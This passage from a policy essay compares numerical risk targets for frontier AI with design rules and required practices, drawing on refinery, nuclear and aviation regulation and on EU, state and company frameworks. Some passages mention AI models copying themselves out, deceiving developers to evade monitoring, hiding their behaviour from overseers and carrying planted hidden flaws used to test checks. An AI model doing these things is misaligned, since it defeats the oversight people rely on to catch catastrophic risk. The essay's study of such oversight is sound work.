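An inspector who only asked whether each document existed could have approved nearly everything in the middle column.

The refinery's injury rate also seemed to show that it was safe. In 2004 the rate was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

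Injury rates are based on plenty of data, but they mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts, not the risk of a major accident. A refinery can halve its injury rate with better ladders and gloves without changing the chance that somebody overfills a tower. It can also put off repairs to gauges and alarms for years without anyone getting hurt.

BP was breaking the management rules at Texas City, so the explosion there doesn't simply show that the rules failed. After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 willful violations at the refinery and fined the company $21 million. But in the ten years before it, OSHA had done only nine of its most thorough planned inspections nationwide, none of them at a refinery. In 1992 it had cited the Texas City refinery over a similar open stack, then withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. The stack stayed in use without a flare, which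 would have burned the vapor safely.

The standard also didn't require companies to review budget and staffing cuts for their effect on safety, though it required such reviews for equipment changes such as a new pump. BP had cut both budgets and staff at the refinery, and the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA extend the requirement to cover such cuts.

### Can the regulator tell a good plan from a bad one?

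A rule that lets companies write their own plans can replace a risk target only if the regulator can judge how good the plans are. Meat inspection shows how hard this can be. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every meat plant it oversees, but Coglianese and Lazer report that they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, because they didn't know enough about microbes to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis.

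US pipeline regulation shows how a shortage of expertise affects the questions inspectors ask. Federal auditors of long-distance gas pipelines follow a 132-page manual, which requires them to interview staff and check whether the operator has considered how different threats might interact. State inspectors of local gas networks use an 11-page form with about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions. Local networks have simpler rules, but the Transportation Research Board committee thinks the form is short partly because some states lack the staff for anything more demanding.

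British and Norwegian offshore regulators replaced their checklist inspectors with engineers and other specialists, who read each safety plan, suggest improvements and then visit to see whether the company is following it. They can do this partly because they oversee fewer than 500 installations. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 installations, so it told companies to hire independent auditors. These auditors add expertise, but an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient.

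An AI regulator would have a big advantage over OSHA because it would have only eight frontier developers' plans to read instead of 25,000. A small expert team could examine each plan closely before a model's release. AI also fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for this type of rule, because nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe and the technology changes too fast for detailed equipment rules.

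Finding the experts would be harder. The National Academies chapter reports that the US pipeline regulator struggled to hire and keep qualified staff, partly because industry paid more. AI companies pay far more than pipeline companies. A government can recruit capable researchers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, but ministers set up the institute to study and test models, not to approve developers' safety plans.

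Even an expert team might not know what makes a plan good, since AI still lacks proven good practice. A competent inspector at Texas City could have asked why the stack had no flare. Someone inspecting an AI developer could notice that a hazard analysis omits a danger other developers have identified, but would have little basis for judging the safeguards.

Management of change is similarly hard to apply to AI. A pump that meets the old pump's specification will do the same job, but a retrained AI model can match its predecessor's test scores and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover. A regulator should therefore not let developers treat it as a like-for-like replacement. Each new version would require redoing much of the hazard analysis, which is a lot more work than reviewing a pump.

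A regulator that can't judge safety plans well can partly make up for it by testing what the plans produce. The Department of Agriculture, for example, reads meat plants' safety plans and also tests their meat for Salmonella. An AI regulator could similarly train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and see whether the developer's own checks find it. If the checks miss the flaw, the plan is inadequate, even if the paperwork is complete. If they find it, the regulator learns only that they can catch that kind of flaw.

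## What AI laws and company frameworks now require

Most AI safety law so far works like the chemical rules. The developer studies the dangers of its own models, writes a safety plan, publishes at least part of it and has to follow it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted versions of this approach, and none has set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

### The European code of practice

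The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant ones have done, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

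The code's safety and security chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign it must consider four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others. For each danger, they write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. A risk target would need the same estimates, but the code accepts very rough ones. A company can give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high", or rate the whole risk "moderate".

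The company then compares the model with the risk tiers from its own framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the highest must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may release the model only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

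Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies must at least set their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them to suit a particular release. This protection is partial, because a company can revise its framework between releases. It must then record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

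The comparison with the tiers must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or users get around the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size.

The code also includes a form of management of change. If further training or new tools undermine the case for releasing a model, the company must repeat the full assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

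The code also has an exemption similar to the one for replacing a pump with an identical pump. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer is exempt from some duties, including giving outside evaluators free access after release. The reference model can be one that was already on the market when the code was published, so it may never have gone through the code's own assessment.

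The Commission began enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It plans to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

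### A specified thief

The code's clearest design-basis rule concerns theft. A company must decide which attackers its security has to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a government. The code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It counts AI models trying to copy themselves out as insiders.

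The NRC's design-basis threat for nuclear plants works much the same way. A company decides whether to plan for a stronger attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, based on which attackers it expects. Companies don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

The code doesn't specify an equally specific attacker for misuse. It says safeguards against people who try to trick a model into giving dangerous help must be "sufficiently robust". Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and releasing it first to vetted users. A company could combine several of these safeguards, but the measure doesn't specify how many a company needs or require them to fail for different reasons.

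### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

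The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models, among other things. California law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could therefore set and publish a very high threshold and still comply. It could also raise the threshold later, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

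Some of California's duties leave less room for choice. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymized summary of these incidents every year. The summaries could slowly build some of the accident record that AI lacks, though mostly for events far short of a catastrophe.

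New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it has the same size thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $15 million even for a company with $500 million in turnover.

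Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the third such state law and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the rules, along with the developer's reasons for them. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions.

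These rules partly address the problem offshore regulators faced when they relied on auditors hired by the companies, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

The audit is also limited to checking compliance with the part of the law that deals with frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a promised test. But if the developer ran every promised test, the auditor could find it in full compliance even if the tests were too easy.

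### Plenty of numbers, but no risk target

The main duties in the code and the three state laws fall into the following groups:

| Kind of rule | Main duties | What the developer or regulator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | None, though the EU code requires an estimate of probability and severity | How much risk is acceptable |
| Design-basis rule | Protect the model from a specified team of thieves (EU); define capability thresholds (all four) | Which stronger thieves to expect, and where to put the thresholds |
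| Layer of protection | Apply safeguards to dangerous models and secure them against theft (all four) | How many layers are enough, and whether they share weaknesses |
| Reasonableness duty | Take "appropriate" measures in proportion to the risk (EU) | What is appropriate |
| Required practice | Follow a written framework, publish reports on new models and report incidents (all four); hire an auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether the practices make a catastrophe less likely |

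Most duties in AI laws and company frameworks are required practices, which are also the easiest to check. For example, an inspector can tell from the dates alone whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours.

The reasonableness duty in the EU code differs from ALARP, which relies on good practice. The code often requires companies to match the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. This isn't necessarily stricter than ALARP, because the code defines best practice as whatever AI companies accept as best. California's legislature wrote that safety would partly depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put this in the law's opening statement of purpose and didn't make it a separate duty.

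The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds in the laws measure the computing used in training and determine only which models the rules cover, so they are not risk targets. They can also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come closer to a risk target because they measure harm, but they don't include a maximum probability. With only the word "material" to go by, one developer could consider a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an incident immaterial, while another might worry about 1 in a million.

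The EU code comes closest to being an exception. It requires companies to estimate the probability and allows them to build risk estimates into their tiers. A company could therefore adopt a target such as Russell's one in a hundred million a year for loss of control and still comply, but the code does not require it to choose any numerical target.

AI laws and company frameworks set no numerical risk target. This is their main difference from aviation and British nuclear power, where the required practices are subordinate to numerical limits. American chemical regulation has no numerical target either, and American reactor regulators managed without one for years. But the reactor regulators did have physical limits with a known connection to harm, such as the one on fuel temperature, whereas AI developers have capability thresholds.

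### How a capability threshold works

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before any of these laws applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions current in late 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and released a third version of its scaling policy in February 2026, so its current commitments may differ from those in version 2.2.

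*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how the companies set their capability thresholds, test for them and respond when a model reaches one.

A developer starts with a harm and works out how a model might contribute to it. One of Meta's scenarios was the automated takeover of a well-protected company's network, for example to demand a ransom. Meta then judged that a model would make this possible if it could solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

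Next, the developer decides how much of that ability is too much. OpenAI wrote a fairly precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it by producing a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Most companies' thresholds were much vaguer. Some referred to "meaningful uplift", or significant extra help from the model, without specifying how much help was meaningful.

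Testers then try to get the best performance out of the model, because a determined attacker would do the same. They also have to repeat the tests as the model develops. Anthropic's 2025 policy scheduled tests by both elapsed time and increases in computing. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Most of the others did not firmly commit to a schedule.

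Whether a model passes at this stage can depend on the safety margin, which the EU code leaves to the developer. Suppose the threshold is the ability to solve 60% of a certain kind of hacking task, and a model solves 58 out of 100. That score is below the threshold, but a model that can solve 60% of such tasks would get 58 or fewer right about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the model is below 60%, the testers need a score of 51 or lower. If they also expect better prompts and tools to add 10 percentage points after release, they have to show that the model is currently below 50%, which requires a score of 41 or lower.

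If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to take measures such as protecting the model better against theft, blocking dangerous requests, or limiting access to vetted users. If it can't provide the required safeguards, it is supposed to stop. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest level of danger until safeguards were ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy included pausing the training of more capable models. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

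Capability thresholds can trigger a set response without anyone having to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. If the threshold is a test score and the framework specifies the response, an inspector can check whether the developer did what it promised. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" requires judgment, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a developer had broken its own rule.

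The safeguards that companies promised were even harder to check than the thresholds that triggered them. Almost no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed. A developer whose model reached a clear threshold could therefore add a weak filter and claim to have responded.

A developer can also change or remove its own thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the threshold in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. A reactor owner can't remove the temperature limit because its fuel would exceed it. If xAI removed thresholds from a published framework now, California would require it to explain why, but xAI wouldn't need the state to approve the explanation.

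### How the 2025 frameworks scored

The same assessment, which the nonprofit SaferAI produced in December 2025, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Its researchers gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two other researchers reviewed the results. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". The highest and lowest overall scores were 34% for Anthropic and 8% for Cohere. The last row of the table shows what a company could have scored by copying the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve:

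| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing and evaluating risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

In the last row, the best provisions add up to 75% on governance but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risks. Governance covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them, and companies can borrow those arrangements from banks or airlines. Risk targets fall under the second category, where a developer would have to say how much risk it accepts and show that it stays below that level.

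Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for dangerous goals in the model itself as exploratory and wrote, "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

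No company showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within its tolerance, which would be difficult to do without first defining that tolerance.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is sensible. The criteria come from an ambitious proposal based on aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, so low scores are unsurprising for a young industry. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. These objections apply less to the finding about risk tolerance than to the rankings, because anyone can check that the frameworks don't state a maximum probability.

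### Acceptable compared with what?

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the open problems in setting acceptance criteria for frontier AI. One is that a model's ability doesn't fully determine the risk it poses. If twice as many criminals try to use a model, the risk rises, but the model's test scores stay the same, and so does the developer's obligation under a simple threshold. Some researchers would therefore derive the thresholds from estimates of the whole risk. Thresholds also work poorly for harms that tests of ability don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

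Another problem is choosing what to compare a model with. Many developers look at marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk relative to a baseline, such as what people could do without AI, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. European transport regulators apply a related principle that requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That makes sense if there is already good reason to think the existing system is safe enough.

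In AI, the baseline itself can get more dangerous. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten such releases, the latest model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though each developer had kept to its own standard. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework had a comparable clause.

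Such clauses make some sense, because a company that holds back may just lose customers to a less careful rival. But unlike a limit on total risk, a limit on marginal risk might not show that the situation had become unacceptable, regardless of who was responsible.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that Anthropic and Meta referred to weighing a model's benefits against its risks. British nuclear owners also weigh costs against safety, but they do so below a risk limit set by someone else. The review cites proposals to let the public help decide how much AI risk is acceptable, for instance through panels that represent different groups. Nearly all of the twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored zero for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance, and Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning research and industry forums.

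## What AI governance gains and loses by the substitution

The argument for replacing a risk target with rules and required practices has four premises:

1. Nobody can verify that an AI developer meets the target.
2. Developers will ignore a target that nobody can verify, or meet it with convenient numbers.
3. Inspectors can check whether a developer follows rules and required practices.
4. Following them lowers the risk.

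The conclusion is that regulators should use design rules and required practices instead of unverifiable risk targets. This depends mostly on the claim that following the rules and practices lowers the risk, because otherwise inspectors are checking the wrong things. The other premises have weaknesses too.

### Didn't aviation verify its target?

Airliners seem to show that regulators can verify very strict targets. The FAA accepts a manufacturer's calculation that each catastrophic failure condition will occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Airlines then fly large numbers of nearly identical airplanes for decades, and these turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations implied.

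John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks these predictions ought to be impossible. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that they succeed because regulators don't really depend on the calculations. In practice, regulators look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and expect the new airliner to do about as well.

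If he is right, aviation offers no method for verifying the risk of something new. It took years of flight records to confirm that aircraft met the target, but an AI regulator has to decide before a model is released.

### Convenient numbers

In nuclear power, many people found a risk estimate useful even though nobody could verify it. In 1957, a US study examined what a major reactor accident might do. According to Downer, that kind of scrutiny ended after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated that such accidents were too unlikely to matter. Evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles. Downer suggests studying the consequences of severe accidents again, however improbable they are calculated to be.

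A developer can also easily skew a risk estimate without lying. Suppose it calculates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, and experts could reasonably put each step at either 10% or 5%. Using 10% for every step gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, while using 5% gives about 1 in 3.2 million, which meets a target of 1 in a million.

But the same 1975 study identified small leaks as a major danger four years before Three Mile Island, so its numbers were more than an excuse. A defender of the premise can reply that the list of accidents and their rough ranking were useful, and that the harm came from treating the total as proof. I think that reply is mostly right, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that engineers should keep calculating and regulators should stop accepting the total as proof.

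Rules can also be manipulated. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that somebody has to decide whether a catastrophe means 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and that a company could push for the higher figure to escape stricter treatment. Boeing's severity rating for the 737 MAX had a similar effect, whatever the motive. Still, a legal threshold is public and applies to every company, so lobbyists have to argue their case publicly, whereas a developer can privately adjust its own risk estimate in its favor every time it releases a model.

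### The easiest rules to check

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specific rules, such as that developers must train models using human feedback, from broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change, but the developer decides how to interpret them, and the regulator then has to decide whether it agrees.

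For frontier AI, "From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mainly with principles, because it is often unclear which practices would keep the risk acceptable. The paper examines how specific the requirements could be for nine safety practices. It concludes that governments could already specify what information developers must report about their models, but that requirements for preventing misuse or checking training data should stay fairly abstract for now.

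One of the suggested principles, that developers should reduce risks "to an acceptable level", is a problem for anyone who wants rules because they can be checked. It is a risk target without a number, so an inspector can't check it without deciding how much risk is acceptable and estimating how much there is.

It is hard to write a rule that both lowers risk and can be checked. A developer that obeyed an order to be safe would be safe, but nobody knows how to check whether it has obeyed. A deadline for filing a report is easy to check, though the report may not protect anyone.

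Schuett and colleagues would deal with this through close supervision. Regulators could demand information and correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practices emerged, governments would turn more of the principles into rules. The plan needs regulators who can judge a developer's choices, but Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise, so they urge governments to build capacity quickly. They also concede that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

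A safety case is another way to connect practices with risk. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want the developer to argue that its system is safe enough. The developer would have to show that it followed its own framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. This is the right thing to ask of developers, but they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that a subjective review might sometimes pass a bad one.

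### Why aviation's practices earned trust

Part of Downer's argument concerns the limits of testing. To test whether an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid frozen birds because thawing dries them out. Specialists still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

Such details hardly matter if the aim is an engine that usually survives, but they matter a great deal if it is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because a condition the testers overlooked could easily be more common than that. Calculations that combine the test results have the same problem, since someone has to judge how independent the backups are. Downer's book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence, where even the most rigorous assessments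 can contain undetected errors.

Airlines got past this limit by flying so many hours that rare faults eventually appeared, and investigators worked hard to find the causes. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, for example, investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue that pressure tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

The lessons stayed useful because manufacturers changed their designs slowly. A lesson about how a particular joint cracks is much less useful if the next airplane doesn't have that joint. Computerized flight controls and composite materials both promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

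Many people died while aviation learned this. In *Book Review*, a review of Carl Macrae's book about near misses, Downer (2017) notes that commercial airplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins (2025) puts the total number of people killed in civil aviation at about 185,000.

Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when designers depart from the usual pattern. The supersonic airliner needed new wings, unusual landing gear and special alloys. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

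One crash is weak evidence for that. If Concorde had averaged one fatal crash per million flights, it would still have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000. Its clean record before 2000 was also weak evidence, since even 50,000 flights without a crash would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 17,000. People who thought Concorde had proved as safe as other airliners overestimated what its record could show.

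Reactors are also varied and few, with about 400 in 2011. Even if all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, that record would have ruled out only a meltdown rate above about 1 in 8,000 per reactor-year. Downer cites an estimate that the actual rate of serious meltdowns is about 1 in 3,000. Nuclear regulators have to rely on tests and models much more than aviation regulators do, although the paperwork in both fields looks similar.

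An AI regulator could copy aviation's rules and get much less safety from them than aviation does. The rules contain lessons from a particular kind of airplane, and they work alongside habits that are hard to put into law. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* gives the example of a rule that new designs need more scrutiny than light modifications. Regulators can write that rule but can never perfectly define a light modification. Companies have to make many such judgments honestly, even when the cautious answer costs a lot of money.

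A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* argues that checklists help in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well, while most AI research isn't well understood. Practices copied from other fields could become symbolic if they don't fit AI research.

### How far ordinary rules can go

Much of a good reply to Downer comes from his own article. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer found this alarming partly because it was so ordinary, but rules and inspections should be able to catch missing bolts.

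His doubts apply mainly to extreme reliability. Moving from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000 requires anticipating problems that are ten times rarer, and each further tenfold improvement is harder. Tests, analysis and oversight work well for most systems, but they stop being enough long before a system reaches one failure in a billion hours.

Frontier AI may be nowhere near that point. If a developer's yearly risk is 1%, simple precautions might cut it to 0.1% without decades of service experience. A regulator could reasonably require those precautions even though following them would never prove that the risk is below Russell's one in a hundred million. Rules can therefore lower risk and still fall far short of the target they replace.

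Regulators still need a reason to think each rule works. Engineers understand why a bolt holds a panel in place, and restricting who can copy a model makes theft harder in a similarly direct way. It is much less clear how far training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces the chance that a determined person gets help, or whether good behavior in a test predicts good behavior afterward. A regulator that gives all these measures equal credit is guessing at their effects, even if it never expresses the guess as a number.

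### What could take the place of service experience?

AI developers can collect some kinds of experience much faster than airlines. A popular model may handle more requests in a week than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime, so developers can learn quickly about bad medical advice, faulty code and common tricks for getting around safeguards. But they learn less about a catastrophe that would require an unusual combination of model, user and opportunity.

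AI developers also replace their models within months. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those reactors were too different from others to reveal much about them. Downer points out that, if so, accident-free years at different reactors can't reveal much either. Likewise, an AI developer that dismisses old models' misbehavior because its new model is different can't cite old models' clean records as evidence that the new one is safe.

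Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulators should focus on large developers as organizations, because companies change more slowly than their models. They compare AI with banking. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something the company does later. A developer's monitoring, security and use of its own models similarly affect the risk every day.

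Under this approach, investigators could study how the same security team or release process performed across several models. Findings about theft or sabotage by employees would probably apply to other models, but findings about monitoring might not, because a procedure that caught a weaker model's deception could fail against a stronger one.

Regulators could also delay the use of new models in critical services, much as civilian aircraft manufacturers adopted new technology after it had been used in military aircraft. For example, they might keep a new model out of power grids until it had been used for two years in less dangerous work. This would produce relevant experience but leave critical services with older and possibly less capable models. Like other staged releases, it would offer little protection against a model that is dangerous from the start.

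Near misses are the most promising source of lessons. Suppose AI developers have 30 serious incidents a year, and one in 3,000 would turn into a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then about 1%. If a new practice halves the number of incidents, the effect could show up quickly, because a year with 15 or fewer would have only about a 1 in 500 chance at the old rate.

But the risk of catastrophe has halved only if one incident in 3,000 is still catastrophic. The practice might have prevented only minor incidents, as better ladders and gloves would have done at Texas City. Developers might also have become worse at noticing incidents or less willing to report them. Loss of control poses an additional problem, because a model that successfully hides its behavior leaves no near miss to investigate.

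Airlines could learn from crashes because there were always more airplanes, and people left to improve them. People may not be able to learn that way from a permanent loss of human control. Developers can stage failures instead, as in the test that planted a hidden flaw in a copy of a model. This is worth doing, but as with firing birds from a cannon in aircraft tests, the staged failure may differ from the real one in a way that matters.

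Experience could gradually show which practices work against theft, common misuse and frequent malfunctions. For a catastrophe with no similar incidents before it, developers have to rely much more on arguments about why a practice should help.

### Adding rules or dropping the target

Even if all four premises were true, they would support adopting the rules but not dropping the target, since a regulator could have both. Justifying a replacement requires showing that keeping the target would do more harm than good, for example because officials would treat the number as proof and stop preparing for accidents. That happened to some extent with reactors. Whether it is enough reason to drop the target depends on what the rules provide and what only a target can.

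### What regulators gain

The clearest gain is easier enforcement. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in a million. The regulator's experts would have to defend every step of that estimate against experts hired by the developer. To prove that the developer skipped a required test, the regulator would need only the records. Buhl and colleagues add that clear public rules make it easier for outsiders to see whether the regulator is doing its job.

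Rules also give developers less freedom to choose favorable probabilities, though a company might still avoid a rule by keeping its training just below a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several possible disputes about how to count that computing, such as whether to include what was used to generate training data or lost in failed runs. These disputes are at least about things that happened, and an auditor with access can settle many of them once the law defines the terms.

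Design rules and required practices can also protect against causes that nobody listed. An accident omitted from a risk calculation doesn't affect the result, but a general precaution may still help when it happens, as the surviving air-cooled generator did at Fukushima. Rules about the company can cover dangers that a model's test scores don't reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a foreign government stealing a secret algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, and a developer quietly abolishing the internal body meant to prevent such acts.

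Finally, required tests and reports produce evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of AI regulation for now. They warn against a law that applies only once a model has shown dangerous properties, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. A risk target can create the same incentive, since a developer that discovers a new danger has to raise its risk estimate. A duty to run specified tests makes it harder for developers to avoid finding dangers.

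They suggest applying the duties to companies that spend, for example, more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The drawback is that a smaller company could develop something dangerous cheaply and remain exempt.

### What regulators lose

Without a number for each developer, nobody can add up the risk. Suppose ten developers follow all the rules. Inspectors know that they comply, but not how much risk each one still poses. If the risks are independent and stay the same from year to year, the totals are:

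| Yearly risk from each developer | Total for ten developers in one year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1% | about 9.5% |
| 1% | about 9.6% | about 63% |

Inspectors would find the same complete set of records in every row. A society might accept the top row in exchange for AI's benefits, but hardly anyone would knowingly accept the bottom row.

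Combining models could raise the total further. Kasirzadeh warns that several models might each be below a threshold for catastrophic risk but exceed it together. In an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer has one model that can work very well on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Checking each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

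Setting even an unverified target would force legislators to choose how much total risk to permit, although the target, like rules, wouldn't reveal the actual total. If the limit for the whole industry were 0.1% a year, each of ten developers could have a share of about 0.01%, much as aviation regulators divided their accident goal among 100 failure conditions. An eleventh developer would need a share too, so either the other shares would have to shrink or the public would have to accept more total risk. Under rules alone, the eleventh developer only has to comply, and nobody has to decide whether the added risk is acceptable.

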